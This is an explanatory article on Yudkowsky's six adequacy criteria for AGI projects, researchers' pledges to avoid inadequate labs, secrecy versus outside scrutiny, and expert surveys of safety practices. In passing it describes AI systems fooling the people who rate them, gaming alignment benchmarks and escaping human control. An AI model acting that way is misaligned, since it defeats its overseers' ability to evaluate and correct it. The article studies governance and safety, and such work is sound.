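# Adequacy criteria for AGI projects and researchers' pledges to work only for organisations that meet them

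## What an adequate AGI project is and why researchers might refuse to work for others

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some AI researchers think any organisation doing so should meet minimum standards before they or their colleagues agree to work there. These standards, called adequacy criteria, cover who controls the project, whether it can keep its discoveries secret and protect its code from theft, what it plans to do with the technology, and how it approaches safety. Some researchers also favour a pledge not to work for organisations that fall short, hoping that a company losing talent will raise its standards to get it back.

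Nobody has settled exactly where AGI begins. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, reviews existing definitions and proposes levels that grade a system by how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks. The vagueness matters less to someone choosing an employer, because they have to judge a project by its aims and practices long before it succeeds.

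A frontier developer, or lab, is a company training the most capable AI models of its time. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, lists seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers who worry about AGI expect alignment to be hard and failure to be very harmful, since people might be unable to correct a system that outperformed them at most things and pursued goals they didn't intend. They distinguish alignment research from capabilities work, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful.

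Training a frontier model takes money, chips, data and people. A rich company can order more chips, but it has a harder time finding people who know how to train a model at the frontier. There are perhaps a few thousand of them, and they know what went wrong in earlier attempts. Developers are also racing one another, so losing even a few months to finding and training replacements matters. Any bargaining power researchers have comes from this scarcity and time pressure. How much they have depends on their replaceability, meaning how fully an employer can make up for a lost worker by hiring another or automating the work. In the discussion under the 2026 proposal, a reader suggested that progress might depend mostly on the amount of resources a company has and only a little on its researchers. The proposer replied that the labs were still generally thought to need their researchers, but conceded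 that the window for researchers to have a major impact might be closing.

### Where the criteria came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote the list of criteria. He had been complaining that "there is no good guy group in AGI", meaning that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no adequate project to join, or even one that came close. An AI researcher asked him what a good project would look like. He wrote his answer in November 2017, and it was made public as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). The six criteria are trustworthy command, closure (the ability to keep code and key ideas from spreading to others), operational security against theft, commitment to the common good, a mindset equal to the difficulty of alignment, and enough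 resources to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

The researcher had asked for "minimal, adequate, and good" performance on each of these. Yudkowsky gave a scale, but said he tends to divide things sharply into adequate and not adequate. A pledge requires that division, because a person either takes a job or turns it down.

"Adequate" here means having the specific competencies needed to develop AGI safely, which is a narrower standard than being decent or honest. *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard* recounts a conversation in which someone, asked what counts as organisational adequacy, listed organisations that seemed generally trustworthy. When the writer asked whether Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, was adequate too, the other person said yes. The writer did not consider Lightcone a high-reliability organisation at all, and pointed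 out that being trustworthy in general is different from having those competencies. A company of well-meaning people could still fail because its servers are easy to break into.

Yudkowsky's criteria fit into a larger plan, which MIRI (2017) set out in its fundraising appeal that December by reasoning backwards from the outcome it wanted. MIRI argued that for the long-run future to go well, humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what a good future would be. That period can begin only once AGI no longer poses an acute risk of existential catastrophe. To end that risk, somebody has to use a new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get one in time was to have an early AGI carry out a small number of science and engineering tasks. That AGI would have to be aligned, and it should be no more capable than the tasks require, because MIRI expected each added capability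 to make alignment harder.

MIRI expected that if anyone did build such a system, it would be because an "operationally adequate project" had a technological lead and understood in detail how its own system solves problems. The lead has to be large enough for the project to spend substantial time on safety without a rival overtaking it. MIRI's description of operational adequacy follows Yudkowsky's list and adds heavy priority for alignment work. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions, but it saw ways that one could come to meet them.

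MIRI therefore thought the most likely route to a good outcome required an adequate project. Someone who expects ordinary engineering to solve alignment, or another technology to reduce the danger before AGI arrives, has no reason to accept this conclusion and may find the criteria far too strict. MIRI presented this chain of premises as its "mainline" scenario and allowed that less probable routes to a good outcome still deserved some of the world's effort.

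MIRI's appeal had named the criteria in public, but Yudkowsky's full document stayed unpublished for four and a half years. Rob Bensinger of MIRI published it on LessWrong on 30 May 2022, with Yudkowsky's assent. He explained in the comments that staff had wanted to release it for years but had never managed a rewrite they were happy with. Bensinger proposed releasing the old draft nearly unchanged, with reminders throughout that it dated from 2017. He wrote that MIRI had become less confident about the best path to a good outcome and now thought that candid conversation in the wider community would improve the odds. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the other leading figure at MIRI, had by then stopped focusing on alignment research because they felt their past efforts had failed. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it expected to prioritise policy and communications over research. Yudkowsky's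 remarks about particular companies in the document reflect his view of them in 2017.

### From a list to a pledge

The idea of a pledge came up in a LessWrong thread started in the same month, *Will working here advance AGI?*. The poster often talked to software developers who did not want to accidentally speed up a dangerous technology. Neither the developers nor the poster knew which companies to avoid, so the poster asked better-informed people. The replies discussed individual employers. One reply ranked DeepMind, excluding its safety team, among the worst places in the world to work, while another called the safety team "a pretty good place". Someone also asked about a maker of supercomputer chips and received only a guess in reply.

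One commenter thought the discussion conflated two reasons for refusing a job, that the work seems unclean and that refusing will have good effects. The commenter wanted people with the first reason to ground it in something better than distaste. As an example, the commenter imagined researchers and engineers signing an "adequacy pledge", based on Yudkowsky's list, to work only for organisations that were adequate on all six dimensions. Organisations could then "see how much talent cares about that sort of thing". The suggestion is one sentence long and doesn't include wording for the pledge or name a body to judge which organisations meet it.

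The commenter also mentioned a fallback in which signers could work for whichever organisation was best at the time if none was adequate. The commenter thought this version worse, and one reason to agree is that the leading company could keep recruiting signers even if it was only slightly better than the next. Under the strict pledge, a researcher who shared Yudkowsky's 2017 assessment that no project was adequate could not work for any of them.

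### Four forms of pledge

Later proposals differ in whom they bind and when. We can compare them using a hypothetical engineer, Ruth, who helps train models at one frontier developer and has a job offer from another.

If Ruth signs the adequacy pledge, she has to assess both companies against the stated criteria. She declines the offer if the second company fails and resigns if her present employer does. Assessing the second company is hard because much of what she needs to know, such as who could overrule its safety staff or how well it guards its code, is hidden from outsiders. But the pledge also gives both companies a standard to work towards, since a company that reforms to meet the criteria can hire her.

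If she signs a non-employment pledge, she doesn't have to assess whether each developer is adequate. She promises not to take a job at any frontier developer, so she has to decline the offer. Consistency would seem to require her to leave her current job too, although the pledge is a more natural fit for someone still outside the industry. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues for this kind of blanket refusal. Its test is whether a developer could notice that its efforts were failing and would then stop scaling up its models until its understanding improved, and it concludes that every major lab fails. For a signer who agrees, the non-employment pledge and the strict adequacy pledge rule out the same jobs today. They would differ only if a company improved enough to count as adequate, because the non-employment pledge would still rule out working there.

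Under a project-level pledge, Ruth keeps her job but refuses certain kinds of work there. She might promise to do no capabilities work, and to join a project her managers call safety research only after deciding for herself that it does more good than harm. She might also promise to keep talking to critics outside the industry, as a check on her own reasoning. She would probably be promoted more slowly and get less respect from colleagues. She would also find it hard to decide what counts as capabilities work. In the 2022 thread, one participant saw a fairly clear division between research that makes a company money and research that makes AI safer. Logan Zoellner disagreed, guessing that the work of preventing a model from producing racist text overlaps heavily with the work of preventing it from killing people. If Zoellner is right, Ruth could miss useful safety research by reading her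 promise strictly, or allow herself nearly any work by reading it loosely.

A conditional pledge binds its signers only once a stated number of people have made the same promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes a pledge to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months, with K still to be fixed. Signers could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or keep coming to work but do only safety work. They would give their real names and prove where they work, but the organisers would keep their names confidential unless enough people signed to trigger the halt. Until then, the public would see only the number of signers at each company, with the companies' names disguised. If the halt came, signers could lose their jobs. Those who lost their jobs while in the United States on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days to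 find a new sponsor.

### Exit and voice

All four pledges are ways for current or prospective employees to put pressure on a company. In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman named the two basic methods exit and voice. Exit means leaving, which here includes declining to join, and voice means staying and objecting. The adequacy and non-employment pledges rely on exit. A project-level pledge is closer to voice, backed by a refusal to do part of the job, while a conditional pledge is a threat by many people to leave temporarily at the same time.

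Both methods had defenders in the 2022 thread. One participant compared AI research to Napoleon's army, which offered a young Frenchman without family connections his best chance of status and security while it spread death across Europe. The participant thought the right choice was to stay out, and that a recruit who hoped to limit the destruction from inside was making a mistake. Zoellner advised readers to join whichever company would teach them the most about machine learning, and to make trouble if it did something egregiously stupid, by complaining to the boss, leaking to the press or chaining themselves to the server. People who had refused every job in AI would not be there to do this.

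An objection from Ruth carries more weight if her managers believe she might leave, but once she has left she can no longer object in meetings. If the people who leave are mostly the ones who would have objected, the company will have less internal resistance than before. Employees who want to move faster can also leave, so a company that fears resignations has to consider theirs too. The commenter who proposed the adequacy pledge pointed to DeepMind's public statements that it would slow down as it approached AGI, and asked how its leaders could do so without immediately losing the employees who wanted to keep going at full speed.

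Whether Ruth should sign any pledge depends largely on three factual questions. People who think she should refuse to work for inadequate projects disagree about them with people who think she should work inside such projects.

It is unclear whether someone in her position can tell which developers are adequate. The 2022 thread exists because its author and the developers he or she advised could not, and Yudkowsky doubted that people with only ordinary caution could recognise the deeper kind that his alignment criterion requires. If outsiders cannot judge adequacy, a pledge based on it will reward the companies that are best at looking careful.

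Signing the pledge is easy for Ruth while she has no job offer to refuse. Keeping it is harder when a company offers her a large salary and interesting work, or when her manager describes a capabilities project as safety research and she wants to believe it.

Even if Ruth keeps her pledge, the company may not change. Zoellner asked readers to picture an employer choosing between them and a candidate slightly less concerned about alignment. If that candidate is nearly as good as Ruth, the company loses very little when she refuses, and it ends up with a less worried employee. If she is hard to replace, or if enough of her colleagues refuse along with her, the company has to weigh meeting their terms against doing without them.

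## Yudkowsky's six criteria for a project worth joining

Yudkowsky describes three or four levels for judging a project on each of his six criteria. A project at the token level makes only a symbolic effort to address the problem. One at the improving level has made some progress, but he still counts it as inadequate. To pass, a project must reach the next level, adequate. For command, opsec and resources he also describes an excellent level, although he thought that trying for it could easily make things worse.

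| Criterion | Token | Improving | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who opposes aligning AGI, or wants an AGI in every household, holds power over the project | A contract gives control of the code to a group inside the project that understands alignment, instead of to the board | Everyone in command, including every board member, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may erase the disks if it tries to open-source the AGI | No outside authority is likely to step in and undo safety measures |
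| Closure | Staff accept that some colleagues want to keep things secret, and can decline to publish at moderate personal cost | A closed group keeps its work from the rest of the field, with the leaders' approval | Everyone understands and agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need to know | – |
| Opsec | Random people cannot wander through the building | "Your little brother" cannot steal the code. The project encrypts its material, and the closed group signs non-disclosure agreements | A major government cannot steal the code unnoticed without a special effort. All staff pass clearance-style screening. The AGI runs in an airgapped server room with cleared guards | Military or national-security grade |
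| Common good commitment | Leaders do not praise dictatorship with themselves in charge, and they make vague remarks about democracy and sharing the benefits | Leaders and staff openly favour being good to people and building a good civilisation. They would release a cancer cure if they had one | Leaders and staff have an explicit long-run commitment to humanity's considered wishes, and put not harming humanity ahead of their other good ideas | – |
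| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI will not automatically do what its owner wants, and employ people who at least appear to work on this | The safety group's work is neither obvious nor wrong, and leaders expect alignment to take extra effort | A technical lead who has proved able to invent deep alignment measures has almost unlimited authority. Everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard | – |
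| Resources | The project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | It is about the size of Facebook's AI lab, and can reach an unusual goal a year or more before the field | It has a two-year lead on everyone, and rivals might not catch up even if they tried | A large part of the research community sees it as the one project that good people join |

Trustworthy command covers both practical and legal control, of a running AGI as well as the code. Yudkowsky gave two examples of people whose influence could make a project fail at the token level. By his account, Google co-founder Larry Page expected AGI to be friendly without special effort, and so might object to alignment work as an attempt to keep the AI "chained up". Elon Musk, who sat on OpenAI's board until February 2018, had apparently wanted in 2015 to open-source superhuman AI. Musk did not control the board,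 but Yudkowsky thought OpenAI would fail if Musk could sway a majority. The provision about erasing disks is meant for this kind of danger. A board would have to agree in advance that employees may destroy the company's most valuable asset to stop the board from giving it away, and it's hard to picture many investors accepting that.

Closure covers what a project's own people release, rather than what outsiders can take, which falls under opsec. Much of the difference between the levels of closure is social. At the token level, a researcher may keep a discovery quiet, but a colleague will say that somebody else will probably publish it in six months, and will find it arrogant to think otherwise. In an improving project, the closed group can hold ideas back without anyone thinking they are boasting or making an excuse not to write papers. An adequate project has no open section that ideas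 could leak into.

The level of opsec depends on which attackers the project could keep out, and security specialists have since defined formal levels that distinguish attackers more finely. An airgapped server room has no connection to outside networks, which rules out renting computers from a cloud provider such as Amazon. Clearance-style screening may protect a project less than it seems to. Raemon, commenting on Yudkowsky's document, noted that neither the closure nor the opsec criterion covers how to teach people to keep secrets or how to find out whether they can. Another commenter, lc, replied that government screeners use paperwork, interviews with friends and family, polygraph tests and travel records, mainly to keep out likely spies, and that they look for people who avoid risk and follow rules. To test whether people keep secrets, lc suggested offering an employee in one section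 a bonus for getting a secret out of someone in another. Managers would then see whether that person reports the attempt, merely refuses, or reveals the secret.

The common good criterion draws more on Yudkowsky's own philosophy than the others do. The adequate level requires a commitment to something like coherent extrapolated volition, his term for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He also wanted leaders who would protect the rights of all sentient beings, including future minds that run on computers. A researcher who shared his fears about AGI but not these hopes might settle for leaders who were honest and wanted to help people now alive. Yudkowsky also had a practical test of humility in mind, writing that if Google or Facebook had consistently thought in the way he described, they would have worried much sooner about what social media was doing to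 people's thinking.

The alignment mindset criterion sets one standard for all staff and a much higher one for the technical lead, who needs what computer security experts call security mindset. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines ways a system could fail and adds a defence against each. Because the fatal problem may be one that nobody imagined, someone with security mindset looks for a design whose safety depends on a few assumptions, writes those assumptions down and keeps checking that they are true. An adequate project also accepts that making a system easier to understand will often make it less powerful.

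The levels for resources mostly measure a project's lead in time. In his summary of the criteria, Yudkowsky put the necessary lead at a year or more over less cautious rivals, but he set the adequate level at two years. He expected that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, would reach the improving level if it started work at once. lc doubted this, arguing that the NSA does well because its staff have tasks such as finding a way into a particular router, where even a boss with no technical knowledge can see whether they have succeeded. In AI research, lc joked, an incompetent employee could keep passing off failure as a breakthrough.

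Yudkowsky added an "unrealistic" level above "excellent" for resources, meaning one global project with so much more computing power and talent than anyone else that it could spend ten extra years on alignment. He advised people not to try to create it, since he saw no way to give it trustworthy command or alignment mindset. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) identifies four priorities and seven safety features for a scenario where the US government takes direct control of AGI development anyway.

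### What happens when projects merge

A small, careful project that lacks resources might consider joining a larger one. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the merged project takes the lower of the two levels on each criterion, because many of the adequate levels are conditions that everyone must meet. For example, everyone must agree with closure, every employee must have passed screening, and every board member must understand the danger. The merged project fails such a condition if it takes in people who don't meet it.

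Alder and Birch are invented projects. Alder is a small nonprofit that is adequate on every criterion except resources. Birch is a rich company where a few employees have started to improve matters.

| Criterion | Alder | Birch | After the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Adequate | Improving | Improving |
| Closure | Adequate | Improving | Improving |
| Opsec | Adequate | Improving | Improving |
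| Common good commitment | Adequate | Token | Token |
| Alignment mindset | Adequate | Token | Token |
| Resources | Token | Improving | At least improving |

Alder's researchers still keep their secrets, but they are now a closed group inside an open organisation and share a building with Birch's unscreened staff. Alder merged to fix one weakness, but the new project is inadequate on at least five criteria. Resources must be an exception to the rule, because the merged project combines both projects' money, chips and researchers. Yudkowsky listed merging with DeepMind as one way for a project to reach an adequate lead. Quickly hiring a hundred people who don't believe in closure would lower Alder's level as surely as a merger would.

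In 2017 Yudkowsky considered DeepMind the obvious candidate for having adequate resources. He guessed that it might have some chance of success if it formed a closed group within the company with adequate operational security, trustworthy command and, somehow, alignment mindset. He thought OpenAI was further behind on several criteria, and that its safety research was better than DeepMind's but didn't apply to serious AGI.

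The way he described a project's chances also helps to explain why he divided projects so sharply into adequate and inadequate. He pictured the chance of success as a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the project's quality. The curve is S-shaped and nearly flat at both ends. In an invented example, raising x from −6 to −5 lifts the chance from about 0.2 per cent to 0.7 per cent, while raising it from 0 to 1 lifts it from 50 to 73 per cent. Yudkowsky put both companies at the bottom of the curve for alignment mindset, where a moderate improvement still leaves failure almost certain. Someone who places today's developers near the middle would value the same improvement far more and have a better reason to join a company that was good but not adequate.

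### The assumptions that set the bar

Yudkowsky chose the levels for closure and opsec for a scenario in which a project has built an AGI but can't yet trust it to carry out even the smallest task that would stop other projects from destroying the world. (To show how drastic such a task would have to be, he sometimes used the example of melting the chips in every large computing cluster, though he said he didn't plan to do it.) The project needs at least another year of work, during which anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and cause a catastrophe.

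A thief would therefore not need to solve or even understand alignment. Yudkowsky thought disaster would follow automatically if the code became public. He still thought disaster extremely likely if several state intelligence agencies or commercial spies obtained it, because at least one government would misjudge the danger and each would fear the others.

This dangerous year is the main reason for strict closure, government-proof opsec and a long lead. If the first AGI is safe to use as soon as it works, or if removing its safeguards wouldn't let anyone do much more harm, there is no such year. Theft would still matter, as it does for any dangerous technology, but a two-year lead would look excessive. If the dangerous period lasts three years, a two-year lead is too short.

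Yudkowsky also thought that a leak of ideas could be about as bad as a leak of code. If the key ideas and lessons of a project on its way to an alignable AGI got out, he expected that others could build an unalignable one in less time and with 10 per cent of the labour. If the original project took 1,000 person-years, 100 people could do this in a year, and a two-year lead could vanish. But if rivals would soon make the same discoveries anyway, or if they lack chips more than ideas, keeping ideas secret gains little time. Closure could then be much looser, though the project would still need good opsec to protect its code.

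The common good criterion depends on a prediction about what happens after the project succeeds. Yudkowsky expected the first usable AGI to be far weaker than a superintelligence, because its builders would have sacrificed much of its capability to make it transparent. It could not defend against a superintelligence, so its operators would have to stop anyone else from building one, which would leave other AGI projects little freedom. It would be simpler and safer to run every further task on the original system. The people in command could then veto using AGI to enhance human intelligence or copy human minds into computers. Even if other groups had AGI, he thought a central authority would have to monitor them closely and be able to stop them.

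With such a veto, a few people's values could decide the long-run future. Yudkowsky's example of a disaster was a universe in which nearly all thinking beings lack civil rights because somebody on Earth decided that minds in computers weren't real people. If several groups could use AGI safely and independently, or if a legislature could overrule the project, others could correct its leaders' mistakes. The leaders' views on the far future would then matter less, and ordinary honesty might be enough. The need for trustworthy command would weaken less, because a reckless board could still order its staff to remove the safeguards.

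Commenter Mitchell Porter challenged this picture, arguing that any group using AGI to stop everyone else from building it would become a kind of world government and would be greatly tempted to use its power for other purposes. Porter wanted researchers to work out coherent extrapolated volition before AGI arrived. Rob Bensinger acknowledged the danger of abuse, but expected working out coherent extrapolated volition to take decades, including years of experience with real AGI, and thought humanity needed a way to survive until then.

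Vanessa Kosoy doubted that an AGI for limited tasks would be easier to align. Kosoy argued that what a given agent wants may have a short mathematical description, whereas an instruction to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects is very complex because of the phrase "undesirable side effects". Yudkowsky replied that human preferences would be much harder to instil, because developers would have to rely on data gathered while the system was still weak, and a dangerously intelligent system could fool the people rating it. If Kosoy is right, a project might never need a long period in which a single group controls a restricted AGI, and the case for several of the criteria would be weaker.

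Yudkowsky later became more pessimistic about what a good project could achieve. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he told an anonymous questioner that a handful of coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later. He blamed the technical difficulties more than the social ones. On this view, a project could meet all six criteria and still fail.

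### Who can recognise alignment mindset

If a company let her in, Ruth could check some of the criteria by looking for guards in the server room and reading the contract that controls the code. But Yudkowsky offered no test for alignment mindset that a person without it could apply. He compared the problem to Graham's Design Paradox, named after the essayist Paul Graham, in which a manager with no eye for design can't tell which designers are good. Similarly, people who have never worried about AI can't tell useful caution from executives' empty statements about safety.

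Yudkowsky's solution in 2017 was to rely on particular people. He wrote that success "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares". He made a partial exception for Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and would not totally rule out a project with Christiano in technical command. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's plan for building AGI was far too expensive, but he respected it because it included a complete argument for why the system would be safe, with assumptions that others could examine.

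Yudkowsky relied on people instead of a checklist because he expected that some of the deep ideas in any plan would turn out to be wrong or missing, and that somebody would have to notice before the system failed and invent new ones. If that's true, a brilliant programmer with ordinary paranoia could follow written instructions perfectly and still fail. But a researcher who doubts Yudkowsky's judgement has no other way to apply the criterion. The people he named as judges were also candidates for the job. By 2022 he and Soares had stopped focusing on alignment research, so a project that took his advice literally would have struggled to find a technical lead. He hoped to find more suitable people among brilliant young computer security researchers, though he admitted this might fail just as badly.

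One part of the criterion is easier to check. An adequate project has written down the assumptions its alignment depends on and monitors whether they are true, so an outsider could ask to see them. Judging them would still be difficult. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and Yudkowsky's criterion will rely on such judgement until someone finds a better measure.

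### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

CronoDAS, another commenter on Yudkowsky's document, warned that secrecy leads to groupthink, and that every extra person who understands a project could warn its leaders before they do something stupid.

Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument most fully in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears, and predicted that they would keep AGI secret for longer. During that time a few dozen people would have to find out whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thought they would most likely end up with a misaligned system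 that they believed was safe. If the system turned out to be aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo had once opposed openness for much the same reason as Yudkowsky, because he thought it would cause a race that somebody careless would win. He changed his mind when he concluded that companies and countries were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expected China's government to find out about an AGI project whether or not the American public knew. He noted that the Manhattan Project had stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

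Under the compromise he now favours, the company would still protect its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. But it would publish what its best models can do and its argument that they are safe. It would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers study the models, and allow employees to criticise the safety argument in public without approval. Kokotajlo estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems.

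This partly reconciles closure with scrutiny. Yudkowsky wanted to hide information that would help others build AGI, and an explanation of why a system is safe doesn't have to include any. In practice the two kinds of information can be hard to separate, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A project with adequate closure would have done the same. Readers can learn that METR relied on hidden evidence, but they can't evaluate it themselves.

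Anthropic lets a few outsiders see safety information that it won't publish. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access like an employee's. The company explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Someone without that access usually can't tell which reason explains a particular omission. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they gave less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

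A project can combine closure with evaluators more easily than with publication, because it can screen evaluators and treat them as people who need to know. Each evaluator is still another person who could leak. The public also gets the evaluators' conclusions without most of the evidence, so it has to rely on a version of the opaque judgement that Cotra warns about.

Secrecy rules also affect employees who disagree with their managers. By early October 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy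 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that they had helped investigate the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI may have enforced a rule that an adequate project would also need, or it may have used the rule to get rid of critics. Ruth would find it hard to tell which, because the deciding facts may be confidential.

A commenter suggested that an adequate project might already exist without anyone knowing. Bensinger replied in 2022 that no project he knew of was anywhere near adequate on all six criteria, and that he didn't think a secret one could plausibly exist without his knowledge. He could imagine a future project refusing to confirm its status to avoid discussing its operational security. But in most cases he would want to announce a project's adequacy loudly, so that anyone willing to support an AGI project would know which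 one to choose.

Such an announcement would help only if people had reason to believe it. A careless company could make the same claim, and Ruth would need someone independent to inspect both companies and keep the findings confidential.

### Staff who leave take knowledge with them

A commenter called Ofer pointed out a gap in Yudkowsky's criteria. Even if a project has adequate closure and excellent opsec, its researchers can quit and join a competitor or start their own company. Airgapping the servers doesn't stop them from using what they remember. If key ideas do save a rival nine-tenths of the labour, a few well-informed people could erase much of a project's lead by changing jobs.

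Such departures are especially likely when a project slows down, and Raemon warns in *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard* that the researchers who leave may do the risky work elsewhere. A company can prevent this only by convincing them of the danger beforehand. This is a good reason for Yudkowsky to insist that everyone on an adequate project should expect alignment to be hard.

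Convincing a whole staff takes time. Raemon looked at Genesis Health System, which runs five hospitals in Iowa and reported a large fall in serious safety incidents after about eight years of work on its management and culture, but wasn't sure whether to believe the figures. Hospitals have an easier task than AI developers because their staff can see when a patient has come to harm. Raemon advised new AI companies to stay small until they had a sound culture and a plan for preserving it as they grew.

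Dividing a project into closed groups limits how much any one person can take away. It also means fewer people understand the whole system well enough to notice that something is wrong.

A researcher who resigns on principle can leak knowledge too. If Ruth leaves her employer because it is inadequate and joins a slightly better competitor, she takes what she has learned with her. The strict adequacy pledge has an advantage over the version that lets signers work for the best company available, because it bars her from taking that knowledge to any inadequate developer. She might still be tempted to found a company that she considered adequate.

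### The risk of creating another competitor

Yudkowsky thought that new projects would usually make the situation worse. When someone persuades another rich person or government to enter the field, the new project will almost certainly lack alignment mindset, because founders who don't have it can't recognise it in the people they hire. The careful projects then have one more rival to stay ahead of. He believed this had already happened. As he understood it, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had been trying to build an adequate lead until Musk made openness fashionable and started an arms race. But other companies might well have joined the race without Musk.

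Yudkowsky was still willing to consider a new organisation under the right conditions. He wrote that if he had a lot of money and wanted to get a serious project out of OpenAI, he would probably start by founding a separate organisation with the OpenAI researchers who could pass screening. They would bring OpenAI's knowledge with them, and there would be one more AGI project. The plan makes sense only if the founders have the alignment mindset that other new projects lack, and their funders would have no independent way to check whether they do.

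Raemon noticed that Yudkowsky several times described something desirable and then warned that trying to get it would have bad consequences. Raemon asked for more work on which approaches were feasible. Reforming an existing developer at least avoids adding a competitor. But the people who join to reform it may also help it build more powerful systems long before it becomes adequate.

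## Criteria built from practices that outsiders can check

Ruth can find out whether a company pays outsiders to test its models before release, but she can't measure anyone's alignment mindset. Researchers and governments have tried to define good conduct by practices like outside testing, which someone can check without sharing Yudkowsky's judgement or trusting the people he named. A pledge based on such practices would be easier to run, because signers who disagree about a chief executive's character could still agree on whether the company had hired an auditor. A company that followed every practice might still be unsafe.

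### A survey of fifty practices

In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate their agreement with 50 such practices for AGI developers (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). The 51 who replied used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A majority agreed with 49 of the 50, and on average 85.2 per cent of respondents supported each practice.

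| Most agreed | Mean | Least agreed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks before deploying it | 1.9 | Notify other labs before deploying a powerful model | 0.4 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Don't deploy a model much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 | Let researchers from other labs scrutinise a model before deployment | 0.7 |
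| Restrict how people can use a deployed model | 1.8 | Notify people whom a model will harm | 0.9 |
| Hire outside red teams, who attack a model to find its flaws | 1.8 | Notify a government body before deployment | 0.9 |

The most popular practices mostly help a company learn about its own model and let the company decide what to do next. Most of the least popular ones would give rivals, governments or the public advance notice, and another would stop a company from releasing a model far more capable than existing ones. Even so, only 16.2 per cent of respondents disagreed with the most disputed statement, which was about avoiding such jumps in capability.

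This near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. The statements were short and general, which Schuett and colleagues suspected raised agreement. For example, respondents could agree that labs should take "adequate measures" against espionage while having different measures in mind. The statements also set no dates, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year and others of the last months before AGI.

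The sample had limits too. The researchers chose whom to invite and thought they had probably favoured people they knew. They mostly picked specialists in AGI safety and governance, and suggested that later surveys include engineers from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The 25 respondents who worked at AGI labs agreed with the list more than the others did, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. People at the labs may see the danger most clearly, or the list may include little that their employers would object to. The survey didn't collect reasons, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

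*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed a wider group of 76 experts, including specialists in critical infrastructure, weapons and discrimination. It asked the more useful question of how well 27 measures would work and whether they were technically feasible. The experts rated a broad range of measures as both effective and feasible, especially reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. These ratings are opinions, since nobody has compared accident rates at developers that do and don't follow the practices.

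### Security levels defined by the attacker

Operational security has a more precise public scale than Yudkowsky's other criteria. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights, each named for the strongest attacker that the defences should usually stop.

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | Nearest of Yudkowsky's opsec levels |
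|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Improving |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Between improving and adequate |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Between improving and adequate |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Adequate |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Excellent |

The two scales match only approximately, because Yudkowsky was concerned with code and staff as well as weights. His "token" level falls below RAND's level 1. The scales match most closely near the top, where both separate a major government's ordinary efforts from its special ones. RAND mainly adds levels in the wide gap between "your little brother" and a government.

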